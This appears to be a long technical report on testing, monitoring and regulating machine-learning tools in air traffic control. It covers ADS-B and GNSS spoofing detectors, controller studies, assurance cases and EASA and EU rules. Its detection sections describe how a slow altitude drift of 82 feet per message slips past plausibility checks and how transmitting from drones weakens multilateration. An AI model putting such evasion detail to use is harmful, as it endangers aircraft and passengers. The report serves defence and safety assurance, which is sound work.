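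The simulated aircraft also follow the software's decisions automatically, often every second. A controller takes longer to review the advice and pass it on, which leaves less time for recovery, but the controller may notice that a track looks wrong. The aircraft may also move differently than the simulator assumed. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023), differences between the simplified training task and the vehicle's actual motion built up along the route, and the vehicle's flight controls had to compensate.

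Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) offer a more realistic starting point in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. They adapted the basic course for trainees at NATS, the main British air navigation service provider, so that software can take its practical exercises in a simulator. For the final assessment, instructors watch three half-hour exercises that the developers have not seen, and grade safety, controlling, planning and coordination. The first two candidates used hand-written rules and mathematical optimisation, so their results are little evidence of how reinforcement learning would perform.

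The course teaches trainees to give instructions that keep aircraft separated even if no further instruction follows. This standard is useful for an adviser that may receive false positions because it reduces the need for later corrections. A provider could repeat the exercises with one aircraft's reported position displaced, first for a single update and then with a slow drift, while controllers work with the adviser. The test should record how many unsafe recommendations the controllers accept, how long they take to notice the error and how much separation remains when they do.

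## Detecting false data and falling performance during operation

Testers in a simulator know which position is false because they altered it. Staff using a tool in service don't know this, so the provider needs runtime monitors to warn them during operation when they should not trust the tool's inputs or outputs. Some monitors examine single messages, some compare several sources, and others check forecasts against what later happened.

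### Checking whether a track is physically possible

The simplest monitor checks for values that no aircraft could produce. *Trust the Crowd* (Jansen, Niu and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor for ADS-B that includes three such tests. The first limits individual values, for example to an altitude of 20,000 metres and a speed of 1,200 kilometres an hour. The second limits how fast values change, for example to 100 metres of altitude and 10 degrees of direction per second. The third predicts the next position from the reported speed and direction, and allows the reported position to differ by up to 100 metres.

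These tests catch crude forgeries and many equipment faults, but a patient attacker can pass them. Ngamboé and colleagues simulated an attack that adds another 82 feet (25 metres) to the altitude error with each message. Their data had one message every ten seconds, so after two minutes the altitude is wrong by 984 feet, almost all of the usual vertical separation. Each step is far below the 1,000 metres that the limit above would allow in ten seconds. A limit low enough to catch the attack would also flag ordinary climbs, because 82 feet in ten seconds is a gentle climb for an airliner.

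### Comparing ADS-B with other sources

Multilateration locates a transmitter from the times at which its signal reaches several receivers. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a message reaches Receiver A 10 microseconds before Receiver B, the transmitter is 3 kilometres closer to A. The method therefore places a ghost aircraft broadcast from a car park in the car park, and an aircraft with a spoofed GNSS receiver at its true position. Price, Ould Slimane and colleagues write in *A Machine Learning Approach for the Detection of Injection Attacks on ADS-B* that the method is reliable only where at least four receivers can locate the aircraft. According to *VizADS-B*, an attacker can also make it less effective by transmitting from a drone or from several places at once.

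Radar provides another independent position, but rotating radars update it only every 5 to 12 seconds. An airliner at 450 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in 12 seconds. The monitor must therefore project the radar track to the time of the ADS-B message before comparing the two positions. Turns make this projection less accurate, so they would trigger false alarms if the threshold were very tight.

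An incident near Washington's Reagan National Airport on March 1, 2025 shows why a separate source of data is useful. Several pilots reported collision-avoidance instructions to descend, but they could see no other aircraft and controllers saw none on radar. CASD Lab (2026) analysed data from the incident and identified the likely origin of what it calls a ghost plane injection attack. The false aircraft appeared in cockpit equipment, not in an AI tool. A false signal does not prove that its sender meant to cause harm.

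Jansen and colleagues developed another comparison that needs no precise timing. It records only which of the OpenSky network's volunteer receivers picked up each message. If 20 receivers normally cover an aircraft's claimed position but only one reports the message, the message is probably false. The team divided Europe into squares about 10 kilometres wide and trained a classifier for each, using 133 million messages from one day and a similar number of simulated false ones. Receivers normally miss 10% to 75% of messages, so the system averages its results over several minutes before raising an alarm.

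The simulated attacks were GNSS spoofing, forged ADS-B broadcasts and receivers under an attacker's control. Forged broadcasts changed the monitor's score almost immediately. The score responded more slowly to GNSS spoofing that turned the reported track away from the real one. The table shows these results, with scores averaged over ten minutes. The last column assumes an airliner flying straight at 450 knots.

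| Angle between reported and real track | Flights detected within an hour | Median time to alarm | Position error at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 76% | 38 minutes | 5 nautical miles |
| 5° | 96% | 15 minutes | 10 nautical miles |
| 20° | 99% | 9 minutes | 23 nautical miles |
| 45° | 99% | 7 minutes | 41 nautical miles |

When a typical alarm is raised, the position error has already reached or passed the 5-mile separation minimum. This check is therefore too slow to protect separation advice, though it could help keep false tracks out of a training archive. It also needs at least three uncompromised receivers. On the day of the test, the area with that much coverage equalled 63% of Europe's surface, and the method cannot protect the open sea.

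Jansen and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the lowest score among the 1,000 genuine test flights, so none of those flights caused a false alarm. The chance that another similar flight would score lower is about 1 in 1,001. The FAA handles roughly 44,000 flights a day, so a monitor with this threshold would produce about 44 false alarms a day on that much traffic.

### What learned detectors have caught in tests

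Learned detectors look for unusual patterns that a fixed limit would miss. The best detector that Ngamboé and colleagues tested uses an extended LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier messages. It correctly classified 98.9% of test data that included slow changes in altitude, speed or heading. Its accuracy fell to 91.1% on an attack that was missing from its training data, in which an aircraft appears to stand still.

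This detector took 7.26 seconds to check a message. In that time, two airliners flying toward each other at 450 knots each get 1.8 nautical miles closer. A detector based on a transformer, another type of neural network, took 2.1 seconds but wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine data, compared with 1.2% for the first detector. Both examine 50 messages together, which is more than eight minutes of data at one message every ten seconds. An altitude drift of 82 feet per message reaches 4,100 feet over 50 messages. The published results do not show how large the error was when the detectors first responded.

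Price and colleagues reported a detection rate of 99.05% and a false-alarm rate of 0.76% for their best model, a random forest. Their detection rate is actually accuracy, the share of all messages, genuine and false, that the model classified correctly. The model caught 98.9% of the false messages. The genuine messages came from a single hour within 50 kilometres of New York's JFK airport, and the training and test sets probably included messages from the same flights. The simulated ghost aircraft had randomly chosen speeds and climb rates, which probably made them easier to detect than ghosts that fly like airliners.

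Other detectors examine the radio signal instead of the message. The detector in *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (Ying, Mazer and colleagues, 2019) caught 99.34% of forged messages with a false-alarm rate of 0.43%. However, the team recorded genuine signals outdoors and forged ones in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs echoes, so the network may partly have learned to distinguish the two places. Like a digital signature, a signal detector would not expose GNSS spoofing.

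| Detector | Attacks simulated | Attacks left out | Genuine data flagged | False data missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngamboé and colleagues | Slow changes in altitude, speed or heading; aircraft standing still | Eavesdropping, jamming, message deletion | 1.2% (3.6% with the unfamiliar attack) | 1.0% (5.6% with the unfamiliar attack) |
| Price and colleagues | Changed path, drifting speed, ghost aircraft | Eavesdropping, jamming | 0.76% | 1.10% |
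| Jansen and colleagues | GNSS spoofing, forged broadcasts, dishonest receivers | Jamming | None of 1,000 flights, by choice of threshold | 4% of flights for spoofing by 5° |

Ngamboé and colleagues left out jamming and deletion because they consider them easy to notice. That is reasonable for a detector of false messages, but a provider still needs a separate alarm for missing data.

### Why most alarms may be false

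Like a readback checker, an attack detector with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if the events it looks for are rare. Let p be the share of flights under attack, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of genuine flights that it wrongly flags. The probability that an alarm is real is then

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Price and colleagues reported a detection rate of 99.05% and a false alarm rate of 0.76% for individual messages. If those rates applied to whole flights, and an attacker interfered with 1 in 10,000 of 44,000 daily flights, the detector would raise about 4 true alarms and 334 false ones each day, so only about 1 alarm in 78 would be real. Both assumptions are illustrative, and no one has measured how often attackers forge ADS-B data.

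The problem would be worse if the rates applied to every message. An aircraft that broadcasts once a second sends 3,600 messages in an hour, and a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.76% would wrongly flag about 27 of them. A practical detector must therefore combine many messages before it raises an alarm, which adds delay.

A second check helps if its mistakes have different causes from those of the first. Suppose a comparison with radar catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine flights, and the provider acts only when both checks raise an alarm.

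| Alarm rule | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 4.4 | 334 | 1.3% |
| Detector and independent radar check | 4.1 | 3.3 | 55% |
| Detector and radar check, with shared causes of error | 4.1 | 67 | 6% |

The last row assumes that the radar check also flags 20% of the detector's false alarms, which could happen if both react to the same faulty transponder. Requiring both alarms also misses more attacks, about one every four days in this example, compared with one every 24 days for the detector alone. A sensible compromise is to send alarms raised by only one check to technical staff and warn the controller only when both checks agree. The detector's 334 false alarms would average about 15 a day at each of the FAA's 22 en-route centers, which technicians could probably manage.

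The same detector would be much more useful where false positions are common. If GNSS spoofing affected 100 of 1,000 flights near a conflict zone, a detector with the same detection and false-alarm rates for spoofing would raise 99 true alarms and about 7 false ones. A provider should therefore set thresholds separately for each region.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Distribution shift can make a model fail even when its input data are accurate. The simplest monitor compares each input with the operational design domain, for example by checking whether the developers tested the runway layout. A model's confidence is a poor substitute, because some models produce confident predictions for inputs unlike any they were trained on.

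Unusual combinations are harder to spot than unusual values. Suppose that an arrival-demand predictor uses the number of scheduled flights and the number of flight plans received. Let a and b be how far today's two values are from their averages, in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between them. One measure of how unusual the combination is, the Mahalanobis distance D, comes from

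D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

If the daily numbers of scheduled flights and flight plans have a correlation of 0.95, a day when both are 1.5 standard deviations above average has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5, which is ordinary. If scheduled flights are 1.5 standard deviations above average and flight plans are 1.5 below, the distance is 9.5. When the two inputs follow a joint normal distribution, a distance above 3.7 should occur only about once in 1,000 cases. Neither value is unusual on its own, but the combination suggests that flight plans are missing.

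This test would not expose an attacker who adds matching false schedules and flight plans. It may also flag a busy holiday that the model handles well. The provider should test the threshold on past days with known problems, then count how often it would have interrupted normal work.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

A fall in accuracy may be the only sign of a change that leaves all the inputs looking normal. One way to detect it is to accumulate errors over time:

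S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + e(t) − k)

Here e(t) is the size of the latest error and k is an allowance for normal errors. Suppose an hourly arrival forecast is usually wrong by two aircraft, the allowance is three, and the alarm sounds when S reaches eight. If a new procedure raises the usual error to five, S grows by two each hour and the alarm sounds after four hours. A single bad hour with an error of nine raises S only to six, and S then falls back toward zero. An alarm set to sound only for hourly errors of eight or more would react to the single bad hour and miss the lasting change.

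The monitor cannot score a forecast until the outcome is known, so if a faulty update affects a six-hour forecast, staff will wait at least six hours for the first evidence of the fault. As in testing before use, the provider should keep separate totals for storms and other difficult conditions.

Staff decisions can make a correct forecast look wrong. If the tool correctly forecasts 44 arrivals and the traffic manager holds six flights on the ground, only 38 will land. The monitor must add the six held flights to the landing count before it calculates the error. The outcomes should come from a separate source, such as the airport's landing log, because false ADS-B tracks could otherwise make a wrong forecast seem accurate.

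### Telling an attack from a fault or changed conditions

The pattern of errors offers clues to their cause.

| Possible cause | Where errors appear | Comparison with radar |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS spoofing | Many aircraft in one region, often ending when they leave | Broadcast positions differ from radar |
| Forged ADS-B messages | Near the false transmitter, or on selected tracks | Ghosts have no radar echo |
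| Fault on board an aircraft | One aircraft, wherever it flies | That aircraft's position differs from radar |
| Faulty ground receiver | Reports from that receiver only | Other receivers agree with radar |
| Distribution shift | Forecasts in the new conditions | Positions agree with radar |

These clues are not proof, since an attacker may target one aircraft and make the attack look like an onboard fault. Automated diagnosis is also uncertain. Half an hour after simulated attacks began, Jansen and colleagues' classifier correctly identified 78.5% of flights with GNSS spoofing and 85.4% of those with forged ADS-B broadcasts. It mistook 13.9% of the GNSS-spoofed flights for normal ones. Distribution shift can also affect their monitor, because normal reception patterns change when volunteers add or remove receivers.

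A controller cannot wait half an hour for a diagnosis, so the first safe response, as in a network failure, is to stop using advice that depends on the doubtful data or model, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for deciding what to do next. After a distribution shift, for example, the aircraft positions may still be accurate and usable, even though the forecasting model needs new training data.

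### Falling back safely

The system should mark a doubtful track instead of deleting it. Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, warn that the risk of treating a real aircraft as false is too high to rely on an algorithm alone. A false track may lead a controller to turn an aircraft unnecessarily, but if a real aircraft is missing from the display, the controller may direct another into its path. Every other tool that uses the data must also receive the mark.

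The tool should then withdraw any advice based on the marked data. Leaving the last recommendation on the screen would be dangerous because it may look current. The controller also needs a list of instructions already given to pilots based on the earlier advice, since a pilot who has started a climb will continue until told otherwise.

Next, staff switch to another source, which must not depend on the doubtful feed. For a conflict tool this may be radar, and for an arrival forecast it may be the older program that counts flight plans. Where no other position source exists, controllers may have to keep aircraft farther apart, which reduces how much traffic they can handle.

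The provider should plan for that reduction before it relies on the tool. Suppose a controller can manage 15 aircraft with the tool and 12 without it. If the tool fails with 15 aircraft in the sector and one leaves each minute, the controller will have too many aircraft for three minutes, even if traffic managers stop all new arrivals at once. If the controller cannot cope with the excess for that long, the provider should plan for fewer than 15 aircraft while the tool is working.

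Before restarting the software, technical staff should save the original messages, their times, the model version, the alarms and the advice that controllers saw. Jansen and colleagues suggest disconnecting receivers affected by an attack until it ends, and permanently excluding any that the attacker controls. They also propose retraining the monitor regularly to keep up with changes in reception. A provider should investigate suspicious data before each retraining, so that an undetected attack does not also poison the monitor.

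### Whether controllers notice false data and bad advice

Human review may not catch false data, though providers often describe it as the final safeguard. The several people who review SMART's recommendations, for example, may all be looking at the same false input. False data and tool failures are also rare and unexpected, and the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists noticing such events as a weakness of controllers and other skilled operators.

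Hagl and colleagues tested eight experienced Swedish controllers in a simulator with six kinds of false data, including duplicate aircraft, false headings and aircraft that stood still. The controllers earned points for identifying an attack quickly and lost points for a wrong answer or no answer within eight minutes. Their average score was −391 in the first run, after a short briefing, and −199 in the second, after a training video. Seven of the eight improved, but none had a positive score in either run.

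The controllers nevertheless rated their awareness of the situation above 4 out of 6 in both runs, so a provider should not treat such ratings as evidence that staff would notice an attack. They rated their workload below 50 out of 100 on average, which suggests that overwork was not the main reason for the poor scores. They must also have lost many points for wrong identifications, because under the scoring rules missed attacks alone could not have produced an average below −100.

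The test was harder than real work in some ways. The controllers used an unfamiliar simulator of Venice's airspace and typed their instructions instead of speaking to pilots. One said that equipment at work would help distinguish a pilot's error from an attack. But attacks were easier to expect in the test, because staff had told the controllers about them and each aircraft had at least a 30% chance of being involved. Another said it was difficult to stay alert at work for something that almost never happens. With only eight people and no comparison group, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the video from that of practice.

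Wrong advice can also draw attention away from the real danger. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people different combinations of two aids in simulated air traffic control. One aid highlighted possible conflicts and the other resolved them. The automation failed once for each person. When only the resolution aid failed, people who also had working highlights noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had the resolution aid alone. In that time, two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each would close the distance between them by about 6 nautical miles.

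The highlights did harm when they failed. Compared with people who had only a failed resolution aid, the share who missed the failure was 15 percentage points higher when both aids failed and 42 points higher when people had only highlighting and it failed. Bowden and colleagues concluded that people relied too much on the highlights to direct their attention. A false position could make both aids fail at once if both use it.

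Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that reliable automation helped controllers detect conflicts sooner and more accurately than they did manually. Performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. It tended to be worse when the aid missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms, but this difference was marginal.

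By contrast, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, found no significant change when automation malfunctioned. They analysed 17 controllers who worked for eight minutes with each of good automation, basic tools and faulty automation. The faulty tools marked conflicts as solved when they were not, or showed conflicts that made no sense. Only 16% of the controllers' worst moments came while they were using the faulty tools.

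This result is encouraging but does not show that controllers catch most errors. The performance measure combined expert ratings, the controllers' own ratings and how quickly they answered a pop-up question. It did not count missed conflicts. All the controllers used the faulty tools last, right after eight minutes with basic tools, so they may have been unusually alert. Some of the faults were also visible on the screen, whereas a well-chosen false position may look normal.

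Displays that show which aircraft an AI agent considers relevant can help controllers notice some of its mistakes. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers used such a display to watch two agents manage a simulated sector. They noticed that one agent was overestimating the risk of a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, when the difference was only 12 knots. This kind of display reveals poor reasoning about correct data, but it may not expose false aircraft positions, because the agent's choice of aircraft may look sensible given those positions.

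There is less evidence on loss of skill. Wang and Schultz (2025), in *Investigating Human Factors Engineering Integration in ATC Cybersecurity Resilience*, warn that controllers who rely heavily on automation may lose manual proficiency, and that controllers often lack cybersecurity training. Their paper reviews other work rather than reporting new measurements. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* tested how 204 university students performed when taking over from automation, but an experiment with students cannot show what happens to a controller's skills over several years.

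*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommends that providers protect controllers' expertise, train them in the strengths and limits of AI agents, and monitor the tools continuously. A provider could measure any loss of skill by giving controllers the same kind of simulator exercise before it introduces a tool and every six months afterward. The tool should be off in some exercises and give wrong advice without warning in others. If controllers start to miss more conflicts or take longer to recover, the provider can schedule more work without the tool.

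## Judging the evidence against aviation rules and standards

A provider that has checked its data, tested its model and planned its monitoring still has to show that the results justify using the tool. It usually does this with an assurance case, a written argument that a system is safe or secure enough for a stated use. The case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

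A case might claim that a tool misses no more conflicts than the program it replaces, and offer a test on recorded traffic as evidence. The argument must explain why the recordings resemble the traffic the tool will handle and why the test counted the right errors. Without that explanation, the case can fail even when all its evidence is accurate. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, warns that a check can correctly apply a written criterion that leaves out part of what the engineers need. For example, a trajectory predictor might meet its limit on average error and still be badly wrong for the few aircraft about to turn toward each other.

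### A worked case for a trajectory predictor

Suppose a provider wants to use a learned model to predict where airliners will be up to ten minutes ahead. A conflict-warning tool will use these predictions, and the provider claims that the tool will warn controllers of conflicts at least as reliably as the current software does.

The case begins with the intended use, which covers airliners above 24,000 feet in one centre's airspace, under radar cover and with a recent wind forecast. It then lists the hazards: the predictor could miss a real conflict, report a false one, or keep using old data without anyone noticing. A missed conflict is the most serious, because the controller has no warning to check.

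To test data coverage, the provider runs both programs on recordings of 600 conflicts that controllers had to resolve. It then counts the conflicts each program failed to predict before the controller stepped in.

| Conditions | Conflicts | Missed by current software | Missed by learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weather | 540 | 10 | 4 |
| Thunderstorms | 60 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 600 | 12 | 9 |

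The total supports the provider's claim, but the storm results do not. They do not show that the model is worse in storms either, because a difference of five misses to two could easily be chance. The provider has to support its claim, so it can either collect more storm recordings or limit the claim to ordinary weather and keep the current software for storms.

For the attack tests, the provider alters copies of the recordings and finds the smallest shift in position that comparison with radar reliably detects. If that shift is one mile, an attacker can move an aircraft's reported position by almost a mile unnoticed, which is enough to hide some conflicts. The provider has to account for this error in its argument, for instance by raising the alert threshold from 5 miles to 6 and showing that controllers can tolerate the extra alerts.

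Evidence on monitoring should show how long an alarm takes to sound after the predictions go wrong. Evidence on fallback should come from simulator exercises in which controllers lose the tool during heavy traffic. Change control means keeping a record of the exact model and training archive that the provider tested, since the test results are weak evidence about any other version.

### Missing evidence that should stop approval

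Some gaps make the whole case impossible to judge, while others only limit how staff may use the tool. A reasonable division for the trajectory predictor would be:

| Part of the case | Evidence to expect | What to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Written limits on airspace, traffic, weather and data feeds | Stop, because nobody can tell which tests are relevant |
| Hazards | Harmful errors and their effects on controllers | Stop, because the tests may measure the wrong errors |
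| Data coverage | Missed conflicts in each condition | Restrict use to the conditions tested |
| Attack tests | Smallest shift that the checks expose; records of who changed the archive | Stop if an undetected shift could hide a conflict |
| Monitoring | Time from failure to alarm | Stop if controllers could act on bad predictions without warning |
| Fallback | Exercises with the tool off | Stop |
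| Change control | Record of the tested version; tests for updates | Approve that version only and forbid updates |

The provider should agree these rules with its regulator before it sees the results. Tan shows why in a demonstration on part of an aircraft wing. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but the precision of the calculation did not meet criteria set in advance, so Tan did not count the stress criteria as passed and referred them to engineering judgement. A regulator could treat a low average prediction error the same way if the storm tests are missing.

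### Binding rules, proposals and guidance

As of late 2026, European providers must follow binding rules on safety and information security, but the aviation rules written specifically for AI are still proposals.

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2017/373 | Binding | Safety of ATM services and of changes to their systems |
| Part-IS | Binding | Information security in aviation organisations |
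| EU AI Act | Binding, but reaches ATM tools mainly through aviation rules still to come | Requirements for high-risk AI |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | General requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation |
| Second EASA proposal | Planned | Application of those requirements to ATM and other fields |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Voluntary guidance | Detailed objectives for machine learning |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | More AI techniques and higher levels of automation |
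| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Development of machine-learned components |
| FAA AI safety assurance roadmap | Non-binding plan | Principles for approving AI in US aviation |

Regulation 2017/373 already requires something close to an assurance case. A provider that changes its operational systems must produce a documented argument that the change is safe, and must notify its regulator, which may decide to review the change first. The regulation does not specify what the argument should contain for a learned model, a gap the newer documents address.

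Voluntary guidance can also become a requirement for a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, a set of extra requirements for aircraft designs that existing rules do not fully cover. It requires applicants to show that they meet each applicable objective in the agency's AI guidance. It concerns aircraft certification rather than ATM, but an ATM provider could write the same objectives into supplier contracts.

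### How EASA would assess the predictor

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first classifies a tool by how much it leaves to people. EASA (2026) described four levels in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Level 0 covers analysis with no link to a decision. At Level 1, AI supports a person who decides. At Level 2, it acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it needs little or no human intervention while it runs. The trajectory predictor would probably be Level 1, because controllers still choose every instruction.

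How much evidence the provider needs depends on the tool's level and on what happens when the tool fails. The safety assessment covers the effects of failure and leads to a software assurance level (SWAL), which sets how rigorous the development must be. Two Level 1 tools, such as an arrival forecast and a conflict warning, can therefore have different requirements.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, includes information security in the first analysis of a tool, alongside safety and ethics, and scales the security objectives separately from the others. One of its examples is a model that improves trajectory prediction by estimating climb and descent rates, which providers with similar tools can compare with their own.

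Learning assurance is EASA's term for planned activities that give confidence in a machine-learned component, from its data to its verification. Two of its objectives, DM-08 and LM-16, are directly relevant to data bias. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), they require applicants to show that the data are representative and that testing is complete throughout the operational design domain. EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into small boxes and checking each one.

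Testing every combination of input ranges quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. If a predictor has ten inputs and the tester divides each into five ranges, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or almost 9.8 million. An archive of a million tracks, with one test point from each, could cover at most about a tenth of them. The provider therefore has to argue which combinations cannot occur and which inputs it can safely test separately.

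Even a full set of boxes would leave untested points inside each one. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone therefore cannot meet EASA's objectives. Mathematical proof can help in some cases. A program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. But a proof covers only the properties that engineers have written down, and it does not show whether a reported position is true.

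EASA's questions for regulators cover tampering as well as errors. One is how applicants made sure that their data were "selected, labelled, protected and representative". Another is how they will detect "performance degradation, data drift, cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour" in service. A supplier that can describe only the size of its archive has not answered the first question, because size does not show who could add or change data.

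The human-factors assessment covers training, alerts, and whether people can override the tool and recover from its errors. EASA says that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. In an ethics objective presented at a meeting in Asia, EASA asks applicants to avoid unfair bias in "both the data sets and the trained models". This objective matters more for a speech recogniser or a flow tool than for the predictor. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also lists loss of skill among the ethical concerns, which applies to any tool controllers use every day.

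### The June 2026 concept paper and the two proposals

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until August 12. It adds Level 3 automation, symbolic AI (which draws conclusions from stored knowledge) and reinforcement learning, which many experimental conflict-resolution advisers use. EASA still lists it as a proposed issue on its consultation page, so providers should not treat it as final guidance.

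mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the paper's opening chapters, explains that EASA would consider a tool's "net safety benefit". If a tool makes operations safer overall, its required assurance level could drop by one step, within firm limits, which could reduce the evidence that a provider needs. A provider could use this only with good evidence of the benefit. In the worked example, the model missed fewer conflicts in total but more in storms, so the benefit would not justify weaker evidence about storms.

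EASA's notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published in November 2025, is closer to becoming law. It proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in all fields of aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported that EASA still had to respond to them as of September.

The general specifications will not settle what an air traffic tool needs, because EASA plans a second proposal to fit them into the rules for each field. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists 17 sets of rules that the agency may amend, including those on ATM, controller licensing and information security. EASA had planned to publish the second proposal in 2026, but had not done so by September and does not appear to have done so since. A provider buying a tool now should ask the supplier to keep its test data and records, because the final rules may require evidence that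 is hard to recreate later.

### Information security under Part-IS

Part-IS, the EU's information-security rules for aviation, consists of two regulations. According to EASA, (EU) 2022/1645 has applied since October 16, 2025, and (EU) 2023/203, which covers air navigation service providers, has applied since February 22, 2026.

The rules require an information security management system, according to Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*. This is a set of responsibilities and procedures for finding and reducing security risks and handling incidents. The system must serve aviation safety, so a provider must consider more than data theft or damage to office computers.

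Part-IS is not specific to AI, but its risk assessment should include a machine-learning tool if tampering could affect safety. For the predictor, the assessment should cover the training archive, the supplier's access, the model files and the live feeds. If staff trained the model on an office network, it should cover that network too, even if no controller uses it. Compliance with Part-IS would not show that the predictor withstands altered tracks, because a provider could have good procedures for managing risk without ever having tested the predictor on such tracks.

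More specific security standards are being developed. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft European standard for high-risk AI that covers data poisoning, tampered pretrained models and adversarial examples. The standard is meant to give objective criteria for deciding whether a safeguard achieves its purpose. It could help a provider write security tests into a contract before aviation has its own standard, though it is not an aviation rule.

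### What ED-324/ARP6983 covers

ED-324/ARP6983 is a draft standard for developing aircraft and ATM systems that contain machine learning. A joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, has been working on such standards since 2019. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), developers expect regulators to accept the standard as a means of compliance, which is a recognised way to meet the rules. Publication alone would not make the standard law.

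The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It excludes software at SWAL 1, the most demanding assurance level. It could cover a trajectory predictor trained on recorded flights, but not a conflict-resolution adviser that learned by trial and error or an ADS-B anomaly detector trained without labels.

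The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors, so a supplier could follow it completely and still have no evidence on poisoning or on whether controllers notice bad advice. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Securing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2024) objected that the standards in preparation covered unintentional errors but not attacks, and called for the first issue to include security. The committee instead approved a security subgroup in July 2025, so the guidance on attacks will be a separate document.

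The timetable has also slipped. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot and aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. Reports on security and human factors have the same target date, and one on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

### How the EU AI Act reaches air traffic tools

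The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in areas including risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. One requirement is to examine data for "possible biases that are likely to affect the health and safety of persons". These requirements apply mainly through aviation law in this sector. Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation, the law underlying EU aviation safety rules, so that new aviation rules on AI must take the requirements into account. EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response.

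The EU changed the Act's timetable in 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the high-risk rules, due to apply from August 2, 2026 or August 2, 2027, depending on the system. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its resolution on the proposal on June 16. IntuitionLabs, a software company, gives the new latest dates as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

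The trajectory predictor's obligations under the Act will depend on when the EU adopts the amended aviation rules and what transition period they include, so neither date is a deadline for it. The delay may give EASA more time to finish those rules, but it does not postpone Part-IS or the existing duty to show that a change to an ATM system is safe. The 2026 law also amends the Basic Regulation, so a provider should check the law's aviation clauses as well as the new dates.

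### The FAA's roadmap and its own systems

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing during use. It favours starting with lower-risk uses and extending approval as experience grows. EASA is taking a similar path, but its concept papers contain detailed objectives that applicants can work through, while the roadmap mostly sets out principles. American research on the detailed evidence is also at an early stage. NASA identified evidence for aircraft neural networks that are trained before use, but called its suggestions for a certification process preliminary.

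Unlike EASA, the FAA both provides and regulates ground systems. Its air traffic organisation assesses changes through a safety management system, in which staff identify hazards, rate the risks and record how they will reduce them. DO-278, an established software standard, covers ground systems but was written for conventional code.

The FAA extended SMART, its flow tool, nationwide before validation was complete and without naming benchmarks. To make an assurance case for national use, the FAA would have to explain why results from around Washington apply to snow in Denver or thunderstorms in Texas. It may have such an argument, but it has not published one.

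### Can existing software assurance cover learned models?

The standards committee considers existing methods insufficient for neural networks. Engineers normally trace each part of the source code to a requirement. They cannot do this for a neural network, because training sets its internal values and no single value corresponds to a requirement such as "predict the turn at this waypoint". The committee would keep the existing standards for the rest of the system and add new ones only for the learned part.

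The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that AI must meet the same standards as any other aviation system. The association considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track how they reach a result. It also warned that a system used outside its intended conditions may give a made-up answer without alerting the user.

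EASA replies that the level of safety stays the same and only the evidence changes. When nobody can trace a prediction to a line of code, the provider defines the conditions of use, shows that the data represent those conditions and monitors whether operations stay within them. This answers the concern about lower standards better than the concern about understanding, because a controller can know that a prediction falls within the tested conditions and still not know why the model made it.

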